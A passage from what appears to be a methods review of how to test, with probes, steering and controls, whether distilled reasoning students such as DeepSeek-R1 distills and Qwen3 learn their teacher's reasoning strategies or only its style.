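The choice of traces can favour the student over the pre-distillation network. If the student wrote them, the earlier network has to process text it would rarely have produced, and its probe may score lower for that reason alone. The teacher's traces have the same drawback, because the student has trained on similar text and the earlier network has not.

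*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* gives an idea of the size of the mismatch. It feeds text written by distilled students to the teacher, the student and the pre-distillation network, and computes the average probability each model gives to the tokens in a sentence. On average, more than 70% of sentences were learned from the teacher or strengthened by training, and the pre-distillation network usually gives these a lower probability than the student does. The pre-distillation network also could not properly produce the marker that opens the student's thinking, so only the student can handle the first token of traces that begin with it.

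An experimenter can remove the markers and repeat the comparison on text from several writers. Traces written by the pre-distillation network favour that network, so if the gain appears on those traces as well as the student's, it is unlikely to come from familiarity. The experimenter can also compute the gain only on sentences to which both networks give similar probabilities. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* finds stretches of such sentences within ordinary traces, but these stretches may contain few examples of backtracking if the student learned backtracking from the teacher.

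### Backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and its student

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to find where the student's backtracking comes from. They had the student solve 300 problems in ten categories, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. For each network, they then computed a vector from the hidden states at layer 10:

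$$v = \text{average state shortly before backtracking} - \text{average state overall}.$$

"Shortly before" means about 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually at the start of the previous sentence. The vector therefore comes from states that do not depend on the "Wait" that opens the backtracking sentence. It also worked better in the later tests than a vector from the backtracking sentence.

The vectors from the two networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that both capture the same representation. The similarity alone is weak evidence, because Tsatsos found that distillation rotated directions built from arbitrary groupings of his prompts about as much as it rotated the direction for harmfulness. Two difference vectors from the same texts may therefore be similar in this pair of networks regardless of how the texts differ.

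Steering provides stronger evidence that the signal was there before distillation. When Ward and colleagues added the vector from Llama-3.1-8B to the student's hidden states, the student backtracked much more, about as much as it did with the vector from its own states. Neither vector made Llama-3.1-8B backtrack at any strength they tried. The success of the Llama-3.1-8B vector is more convincing because the student wrote all the traces, and text unfamiliar to Llama-3.1-8B should have made its vector worse.

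The layer-10 vector seems to act on something that later layers of the student turn into backtracking. It does not work simply by making the word "wait" more likely. Ward and colleagues multiplied the vector by the matrix that turns a final hidden state into a score for each token, and found no notable increase for tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers directly raised these tokens' scores but were less effective at producing backtracking.

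The same vector did poorly as a probe. Ward and colleagues projected the student's hidden states onto it and found high values throughout the traces, including many places without backtracking. Some backtracking also occurred where the values were low. They suggest that the vector is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. But they examined individual traces and did not fit a classifier, so a trained probe might predict backtracking much better from the same states.

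The experiment's main weakness is its measure of backtracking, which is the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Ward and colleagues judged that about 83% of the sentences this measure picks out do backtrack. GPT-4o's labels matched the measure less often, and the match rate fell as steering became stronger.

| Steering strength | Sentences with the keyword that GPT-4o also labelled backtracking | Backtracking sentences, by GPT-4o's labels, that contained the keyword |
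|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% |

Some of the "waits" added at the higher strengths may therefore have been wording without a change in reasoning. GPT-4o is also an imperfect standard, because it sometimes labeled real backtracking as something else, such as estimating uncertainty.

Random noise also raised the count, though much less than the backtracking vector did, so the student may write "Wait" whenever something disturbs its hidden states. The steering test on Qwen3-14B needed random directions as controls for a similar reason.

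Counting words could also miss an effect of steering in Llama-3.1-8B. Before distillation, the model may not have usually marked corrections with "wait" or "hmm". If the vector had made it retract steps in other words, the count would have stayed at zero. A stronger test would have a judge who doesn't know which texts were steered look for retracted steps in any wording, in both models.

Even with these doubts, the result suggests that a same-text comparison could show no gain for a student that reasons very differently from its pre-distillation network. Llama-3.1-8B already contained the vector, whatever it represents, and distillation seems to have connected it to a new behaviour. Distillation may therefore change how a network uses a signal without changing whether a probe can read it.

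### New features, or the word "wait"?

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, find more that is new in the student. They compared Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with the students that DeepSeek distilled from them. Their tool was a crosscoder, a small network that learns one list of features for two models at once. It describes each pair of hidden states as a sum of a few active features, and every feature has one vector for the student, $d_S$, and one for the pre-distillation network, $d_P$. The relative size of the vectors indicates where a feature belongs:

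$$\frac{\lVert d_S \rVert_1}{\lVert d_S \rVert_1 + \lVert d_P \rVert_1}.$$

$\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the vector $d$. The ratio is 0.5 for a feature that both networks share equally, close to 1 for one that only the student has, and close to 0 for one that only the pre-distillation network has.

Most of the 32,768 features had a ratio near 0.5. GPT-4o-mini described the 100 features with the highest ratios, which included verification of a result and self-reflection, where the student's text expresses doubt about its last step, often with the word "wait". Some features with the lowest ratios also responded to reasoning, but Baek and Tegmark believe these capture only the token "wait", and they could not make the pre-distillation network correct itself more by manipulating these features.

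That suspicion also applies to the student's features. Baek and Tegmark identified four kinds of reasoning by their cue words: "Wait" for self-reflection, "Therefore" and "Thus" for deduction, "Alternatively" for alternative reasoning, and "But" and "However" for contrast. They removed features that were often active at these words and measured how much less likely the words became. The student's scores for the words dropped clearly, but the pre-distillation network's scores hardly changed. This shows that the features help the student produce the words, but a pure style feature would do the same.

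The choice of features may explain part of the difference between the networks. Baek and Tegmark removed only features with a ratio above 0.5, whose vectors are by definition larger in the student. Removing a feature subtracts its vector from the hidden state, so the student's states changed more than those of the pre-distillation network. Repeating the test with features whose vectors are the same size in both networks would show whether the student also uses shared features differently, as Ward and colleagues' result suggests.

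Adding a single feature's vector made the student check its answer to "What is 5-1?" several times before it stopped, and adding another's made it solve a number sequence with far less hesitation. These changes affect more than one word, but length and hesitation are as much matters of style as of strategy. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) also cites later work in which many supposed reasoning features responded to a few cue words inserted into text that contained no reasoning.

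### Attention to the same sentences

A student could also learn from its teacher which sentences in a trace matter. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hiding in Plain Sight* by comparing the two models' attention on the same text. Their teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself a distilled model, and their student was Llama-3.2-3B. In each model, they selected the attention heads that concentrate most on a few earlier sentences. They then scored every sentence in 128 of the teacher's traces by how much attention it received through these heads from much later sentences.

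| Agreement with the teacher | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, MATH | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Rank correlation, MMLU | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of the five highest-scoring sentences, MATH | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Overlap of the five highest-scoring sentences, MMLU | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The overlap is the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this overlap corresponds to about 2.5 shared sentences out of five before distillation and 2.9 after.

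Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's key sentences. But most of the agreement was there before distillation, when Llama-3.2-3B had not yet trained on any of the teacher's traces. Some of that agreement may come from simple properties of the text that affect attention in any language model, such as a sentence's position. Distillation could account only for the increases of 0.08 and 0.04 in rank correlation, and Hartman and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them.

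The increases may also have causes other than a better sense of what matters in an argument. The teacher wrote the traces, so training made them more familiar to the student. Many key sentences also express doubt or announce a plan, often with a stock phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". A student that had only learned to attend to those phrases would also agree more with its teacher. Repeating the comparison on traces with the stock phrases replaced would test this.

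### A sibling trained on the style

A gain over the pre-distillation network includes the effects of everything that changed during distillation. To find out how much of the gain depends on the teacher's reasoning, an experimenter can train a second student from the same checkpoint on traces that imitate only the teacher's style. The difference $F_S - F_B$ then measures that part of the gain, where $F_S$ is the original student's strategy-following rate and $F_B$ is the second student's.

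Lippmann and Yang built such siblings by having GPT-4o imitate R1's traces, but they tested only accuracy and did not use probes. They prompted GPT-4o to follow four stages they had found in about 17,000 of R1's successful traces: framing the problem, exploring, verifying and combining the results. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and two larger students, and added a version trained on answers without traces. The scores are percentages on MATH500.

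| Student | Before | R1's traces | GPT-4o in R1's style | The same style, wrong answers | Answers without traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 40.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 52.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |

The Llama sibling achieved 87% of the improvement that R1's traces produced, the Ministral sibling 95% and the Qwen sibling 54%. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems, the Qwen sibling rose from 16.7% to 46.7%, while its teacher, GPT-4o, solved only 16.7% with the same prompt. The sibling can hardly have copied an ability that its teacher lacked, so the traces more likely taught it to work at greater length with skills it already had.

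These traces differ in more than style. The prompt instructed GPT-4o to test intermediate results, consider alternatives and backtrack as much as possible, which are instructions about method, and it raised GPT-4o's MATH500 score from 75.4% to 81.2%. If a probe found the same strategy-following rate in the student and in a sibling trained on these traces, that rate would not require R1's own reasoning, but style alone might not be enough to produce it.

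For the invented example, a cleaner sibling would train only on backward proofs, half in numbered blocks and half in continuous prose. It would learn both of the teacher's layouts without training on a proof by cases. If a student followed strategy much better than this sibling, it would have gained something from the teacher's proofs by cases that practice with the layouts does not provide.

Two students can also differ by chance, so the experimenter needs to measure ordinary variation. Kim and colleagues did this by training students on separate halves of the same teacher's traces, then comparing how much the students' weights differed between halves with how much they differed between teachers. Their teachers ranged from a model that reasons at length to one that answers briefly. Among the resulting students, reflective words and length fell together, so the outputs alone could not show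 which of the two a student had learned. Similarly, if style and strategy changed together from one teacher to the next, a probe's gain could not show which of them a student had learned.

### Blocking the student's distinctive words

One can also prevent a finished student from writing the teacher's typical words, which avoids training a sibling. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on R1's solutions to 920 competition problems. The student used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" about as often as R1 does, though the network rarely used them before distillation. The researchers blocked 16 of these expressions while the student solved new problems. For comparison, they tested three models that other groups had trained from the same checkpoint by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and uses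 no teacher's traces.

| Accuracy | Before distillation | Student | Student with words blocked | Best reinforcement-learning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 61.2% | 50.3% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 52.9% | 38.0% | 33.3% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9% | 34.6% | 26.4% | 20.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 57.7% |
| MATH500 | 70.1% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 90.7% |

Hu and colleagues call the blocked student's performance "comparable", meaning comparable to the reinforcement-learning models. On AIME 2024, the blocked student scored 10.9 points below the unblocked one, losing about a quarter of the improvement from distillation. On MATH500, it lost only 9% of the improvement. On AIME 2025, it scored 14.9 points lower, or 12.0 points lower using the unblocked score of 50.0% that the paper gives elsewhere.

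They infer that the student had learned more than a few key words. The result supports this, but in one example the student got around the block by switching to Chinese in the middle of a solution and writing the Chinese for "but" and "but wait". This kept the function of the blocked words, and arguably their style. The list also included "but", "me" and "though", which ordinary explanations need, so part of the loss may come from awkward writing rather than poorer reasoning.

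The choice of teacher mattered more than the block. Qwen2.5-32B scored 12.5% on AIME 2024 after training on ordinary GPT-4o solutions and 61.2% after training on R1's solutions to the same problems. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to flexible reasoning that GPT-4o lacks. Lippmann and Yang trained a related Qwen model with GPT-4o as the teacher, and it reached 46.7%, but they prompted GPT-4o for that kind of reasoning and its phrases, used about 20 times as many traces, and started from a model already tuned to follow instructions.

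Traces from a blocked student would also be useful for probing, because they contain backtracking without the usual English cue words. An experimenter could run them through both the student and the pre-distillation network, then apply probes fitted on ordinary traces. The Chinese passages need a separate score, since a network trained on both languages may represent the Chinese and English words for "but" similarly.

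## How should the controls be combined on one student?

Running a text through a trained network takes seconds, while training a sibling student can take days. A study of one student can therefore start with the labels and the texts, and train new models only if the quicker controls don't fully explain the probe's results. The plan below follows this order for the invented teacher that solves some problems by cases and others by working backwards.

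### Six steps and when to stop

The experimenter picks 600 problems that the student has not trained on and has the teacher solve each one both by cases and by working backward, so the topic can't reveal the strategy. A single language model then rewrites the solutions into all four combinations of strategy and style, which gives 2,400 texts. Two of the combinations are the usual ones, cases in numbered blocks and backward proofs in prose, and the other two swap the styles.

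| Step | What it needs | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count how often category, source, length and style coincide | The teacher's traces | The source fully determines the category |
| 2. Have people name the strategy in a sample of all four versions | Two or three annotators | They can't name it once the style has changed |
| 3. Fit a text-only baseline on all four versions | A laptop | The baseline is nearly perfect |
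| 4. Fit probes on the student, with real and with random labels | One pass of the texts through the student | The probe adds nothing to the baseline |
| 5. Repeat step 4 on the pre-distillation network and several untrained ones | One pass through each network | The pre-distillation network does as well as the student |
| 6. Train siblings on the style alone, and repeat the distillation itself | Several training runs | |

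The first three steps don't involve the student, so it makes sense to try them on 50 problems before rewriting the other 550. If the baseline at step 3 is nearly perfect, telltale words survived the rewriting. The versions then need to be improved, because no probe could do much better than that baseline.

Step 4 also needs few resources. For a network the size of Qwen3-14B, the hidden states of all 40 layers at one token position take up about 1 GB for the 2,400 texts. If the probe neither beats the baseline nor adds to it in conditional probing, the procedure can stop there, because there is no sign of strategy whose origin the later steps could trace. If it stops at step 5 instead, the student may still represent the strategy well, but there is no gain for a sibling to explain.

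The experimenter should write these rules down before fitting the first probe. Otherwise, they may respond to a disappointing result by trying other layers or token positions until one looks good.

### Splitting by problem and choosing the layer

The 600 problems could be split into 300 for fitting the probes, 100 for choosing the layer and the penalty on large weights, and 200 for the final test. All four versions of a problem should be in the same part of the split.

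This matters even though every problem occurs equally often in both categories. The two proofs by cases for one problem share phrases such as "both terms are even", whatever their layout. If the block version were in the training data and the prose version in the test data, a probe could label the prose version correctly by matching a phrase from training. It would then appear to detect strategy across styles even though it had used only the shared wording.

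Choosing the layer by its accuracy on the test data also inflates the result. Suppose no layer of a 40-layer student encodes the strategy, so every probe has an expected accuracy of 50%. With 400 independent test texts, the measured accuracy at each layer has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the best of 40 independent results would average about 55.4%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real bias would be smaller, but it could still be mistaken for a weak signal.

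Sahoo and colleagues chose layer 32 by the same cross-validated accuracy that they report, which can inflate the score. This hardly matters here, because chance variation can't raise a probe's accuracy from chance level to 100% on 750 problems. Jeong and colleagues plot the best layer for each operation in their main figure, but for most of their further tests on Qwen3-8B they average over layers 10 to 30. Averaging over a range fixed in advance avoids this inflation, but it gives a lower score if only a few layers carry the signal.

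A comparison with the pre-distillation network should use each network's own best layer, chosen on the same 100 problems. Distillation may move the signal to a different depth, and reusing the student's best layer for the earlier network would then make that move look like a gain.

### Intervals that resample whole problems

Hidden states from one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of states from separate problems. If each problem contributes $m$ states and the correctness of two states from the same problem has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by the factor

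$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 labelled spans per trace and a correlation of 0.2 between spans in the same trace, the sampling variance is 4.8 times what it would be if the spans were independent. A test set of 1,000 spans from 50 traces therefore gives about as much information as 208 independent spans. A confidence interval that treats all 1,000 as independent is less than half as wide as it should be.

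A bootstrap over problems accounts for the correlation without estimating it. The experimenter draws 200 problems at random from the 200 test problems, allowing repeats, keeps every version of each drawn problem, and recomputes the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. To compare two networks, the experimenter uses the same draw for both and records the difference in score. This removes the variation from some problems being hard for both.

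Jeong and colleagues used 5,000 bootstrap samples but resampled single spans, so their intervals are probably too narrow. Wider intervals would still support their claim that the operations are decodable, because the lowest limit among their 48 AUROC intervals is 0.768, far above the chance level of 0.5. Smaller differences, such as the 0.041 gain over the text-only baseline for Qwen2.5-7B, are less certain.

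*Beyond Imitation* handles a similar problem well. It gives students of different sizes the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and has each student finish it four times from each point. Each student therefore produces 12,000 continuations from only 1,000 solutions. The study averages each student's 12 results per solution and compares the students solution by solution, so the repeated attempts don't inflate the sample size.

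Resampling the test problems shows how much the result depends on those problems, but not how much it depends on the student. A second distillation run, with the traces in another order, could produce a student with a different score, so a claim about what distillation does, rather than about one student, requires repeated runs. Suppose three students trained by the same recipe gain 11, 18 and 25 points over the pre-distillation network. The average gain is 18 points, but with only three runs its 95% interval is about 1 to 35.

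Other random choices take less compute to repeat. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so refitting it from another random start changes little. The experimenter should instead repeat the split into training and test problems, redraw the random labels, and reinitialise the untrained networks. Jeong and colleagues fixed one seed for their splits, samples and random baselines. This makes those steps reproducible, but we can't tell from one seed how much the results would vary with another split.

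### The ceiling set by wrong labels

A probe can only score as well as the labels allow. Suppose the labeller assigns the wrong one of two strategies to a share $e$ of the traces, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. A probe that identifies the true strategy with accuracy $q$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$A = q(1-e) + (1-q)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{A-e}{1-2e}.$$

With 5% wrong labels, a perfect probe scores 95%, the same as in the invented example. A measured 90% would mean a true accuracy of $0.85/0.90$, or 94.4%.

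A probe that scores above the ceiling may be reading wording rather than strategy. If the labeller relies on headings such as "Case 1", a probe that reads the same headings can match every label, while a perfect strategy probe would match only 95% of them.

The results on eight operations may be an example. For a perfect probe that gives every span a clear yes or no, the highest possible AUROC on one operation is

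$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - n),$$

where $p$ is the share of spans with that label that truly belong to the operation, and $n$ is the share of all other spans that do. GPT-5's labels matched the human majority on 64 of 84 spans, so $p$ is about 0.762. If the disagreements spread evenly over the other seven operations, $n$ is about 0.034, and the ceiling is 0.864. Sampling error in the 84 spans puts it between roughly 0.81 and 0.91. The probe on Qwen3-8B scored 0.937.

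The probe may share some of GPT-5's labelling habits, but its graded scores could also explain the excess. If GPT-5 and the annotators disagree mostly about ambiguous spans, and the probe gives those spans middling scores, its AUROC can exceed this ceiling without any shared habits. Scoring the probe against the human labels would help decide between these explanations, but it would require many more than 84 spans.

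### Three students with the same 95%

The three students in the next table have the same architecture and were trained on the same teacher's traces, but started from different checkpoints. All figures are invented, and the labels contain no errors. "All four versions" refers to probes and baselines fitted on all four combinations.

| Measurement | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
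| Usual versions, student | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Usual versions, random labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Usual versions, text-only baseline | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Usual versions, untrained network | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Usual versions, pre-distillation network | 85% | 94% | 85% |
| Strategy-following rate, student | 6% | 80% | 80% |
| All four versions, text-only baseline | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All four versions, student | 61% | 90% | 90% |
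| All four versions, pre-distillation network | 60% | 89% | 72% |
| All four versions, sibling trained on the style | not needed | not needed | 74% |

The usual versions of the controls do not distinguish A from C. Both students have a selectivity of 45 points, score 35 points above the untrained network, and gain 10 points over their pre-distillation networks. An experimenter who stopped there might report that A and C had learned the teacher's strategies and that B had not. That would be wrong about A, and it would miss that B represents the strategies at least as well as C does.

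A differs from the other two on the style-swapped texts, where its probe follows the style 94% of the time. A probe fitted on all four versions does no better than word counts. The experimenter can claim that A's 95% reflects wording and layout, and that a linear probe found no strategy at the chosen layer and token. A could still represent strategy at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe can't use.

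Before accepting even that, the experimenter should check that A can process the swapped texts normally. The method from *Beyond Imitation* could test this. If A completes half-finished swapped proofs about as often as half-finished usual ones, unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the low rate.

The experimenter can tell B from C only by also probing the pre-distillation networks on all four versions. For B, the difference between the networks before and after distillation is one point, with an interval of perhaps −1 to 3. The experimenter can conclude that B's hidden states distinguish the two strategies in either style, and that distillation improved this by at most three points, but not that distillation had no effect.

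For C the difference is 18 points, with an interval of perhaps 14 to 22. The sibling trained only on backward proofs, in both layouts, accounts for 2 of those points. The experimenter can claim that distillation made the strategies easier to read from C, and that practice with the teacher's layouts explains little of the gain. Extending these claims to distillation from this teacher in general would require several students like C.

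Real students will probably fall between these patterns, and the intervals then matter more than the labels A, B and C.

### How close published work comes

A brief literature search found no study that decodes a teacher's reasoning category from a distilled student with all of these controls, but the search was too short to rule one out. Several studies have run parts of the plan.

| Study | What it looked for in the hidden states | Controls it ran |
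|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | Eight operations in mathematical traces | Random labels, position, text-only baselines, competing cue words |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Deduction, induction or abduction, by dataset | Shuffled labels, a probe for the dataset, regression on format, random steering directions |
| Choo and colleagues | What a user's request calls for | Text-only baselines, misleading wording, splits by family of requests |
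| Devbunova | Evaluation or deployment | All four combinations of context and format |
| Tsatsos | Harmful or harmless requests | A text-only baseline, and the same text through students and pre-distillation networks |
| Ward and colleagues | A direction for backtracking | The same traces through student and pre-distillation network, and steering with random noise |

The two studies of reasoning categories did not use style-swapped texts or compare their results with those from a pre-distillation or untrained network. Tsatsos has the right pairs of networks for this comparison, but his labels describe requests rather than reasoning. Ward and colleagues come closest to addressing the question about distillation, but they did not fit a classifier or vary the style.

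Other work compares students with earlier models by their output alone. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* uses sentence probabilities. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured whether models write longer traces for problems that take people longer. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 on average for six students distilled from it, and 0.53 for the students' undistilled counterparts. They conclude that students copy the length of the teacher's reasoning but not how it adapts to difficulty.

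That is a warning about style, but the comparison has two mismatches that a probing study should avoid. The researchers chose instruction-tuned counterparts to control for the ability to follow instructions, but the student based on Llama-3.1-8B started from the base model. They also counted only the tokens between the thinking markers for students, but the whole answer for the counterparts.

### Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B are themselves students

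Jeong et al. and Sahoo et al. both probed distilled models, although neither study set out to examine distillation. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the largest Qwen3 models went through all four stages of training after pretraining. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B instead learned from larger models, using about a tenth of the computing time. They first trained on text from the larger models. They then generated their own text and were trained to bring their next-token probabilities closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

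Neither study compared its model with an earlier checkpoint, so neither can show whether distillation created, strengthened or preserved what its probes detected. Jeong and colleagues also probed one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored lower than Qwen3-8B. That difference is weak evidence about distillation because the two models were pretrained differently and each processed its own traces.

The missing comparison would be easy to run because the Qwen Team has publicly released its models. Its report evaluates Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, the natural choices for the pre-distillation networks. Running Qwen3-8B's labelled traces through Qwen3-8B-Base and refitting the probes would complete most of step 5 without training any language model. The four rewritten versions would still be needed to separate strategy from style.

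Even then, the base models have been trained on other models' reasoning. The Qwen Team used earlier models, including one specialised in mathematics, to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and other material for pretraining. A later pretraining stage of about 5 trillion tokens contained a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. Qwen3-8B-Base already scores 60.8% on MATH when given four worked examples. If the base model matched Qwen3-8B on every version of the texts, the strategy would predate the final distillation, but it could still have come from another model's text.
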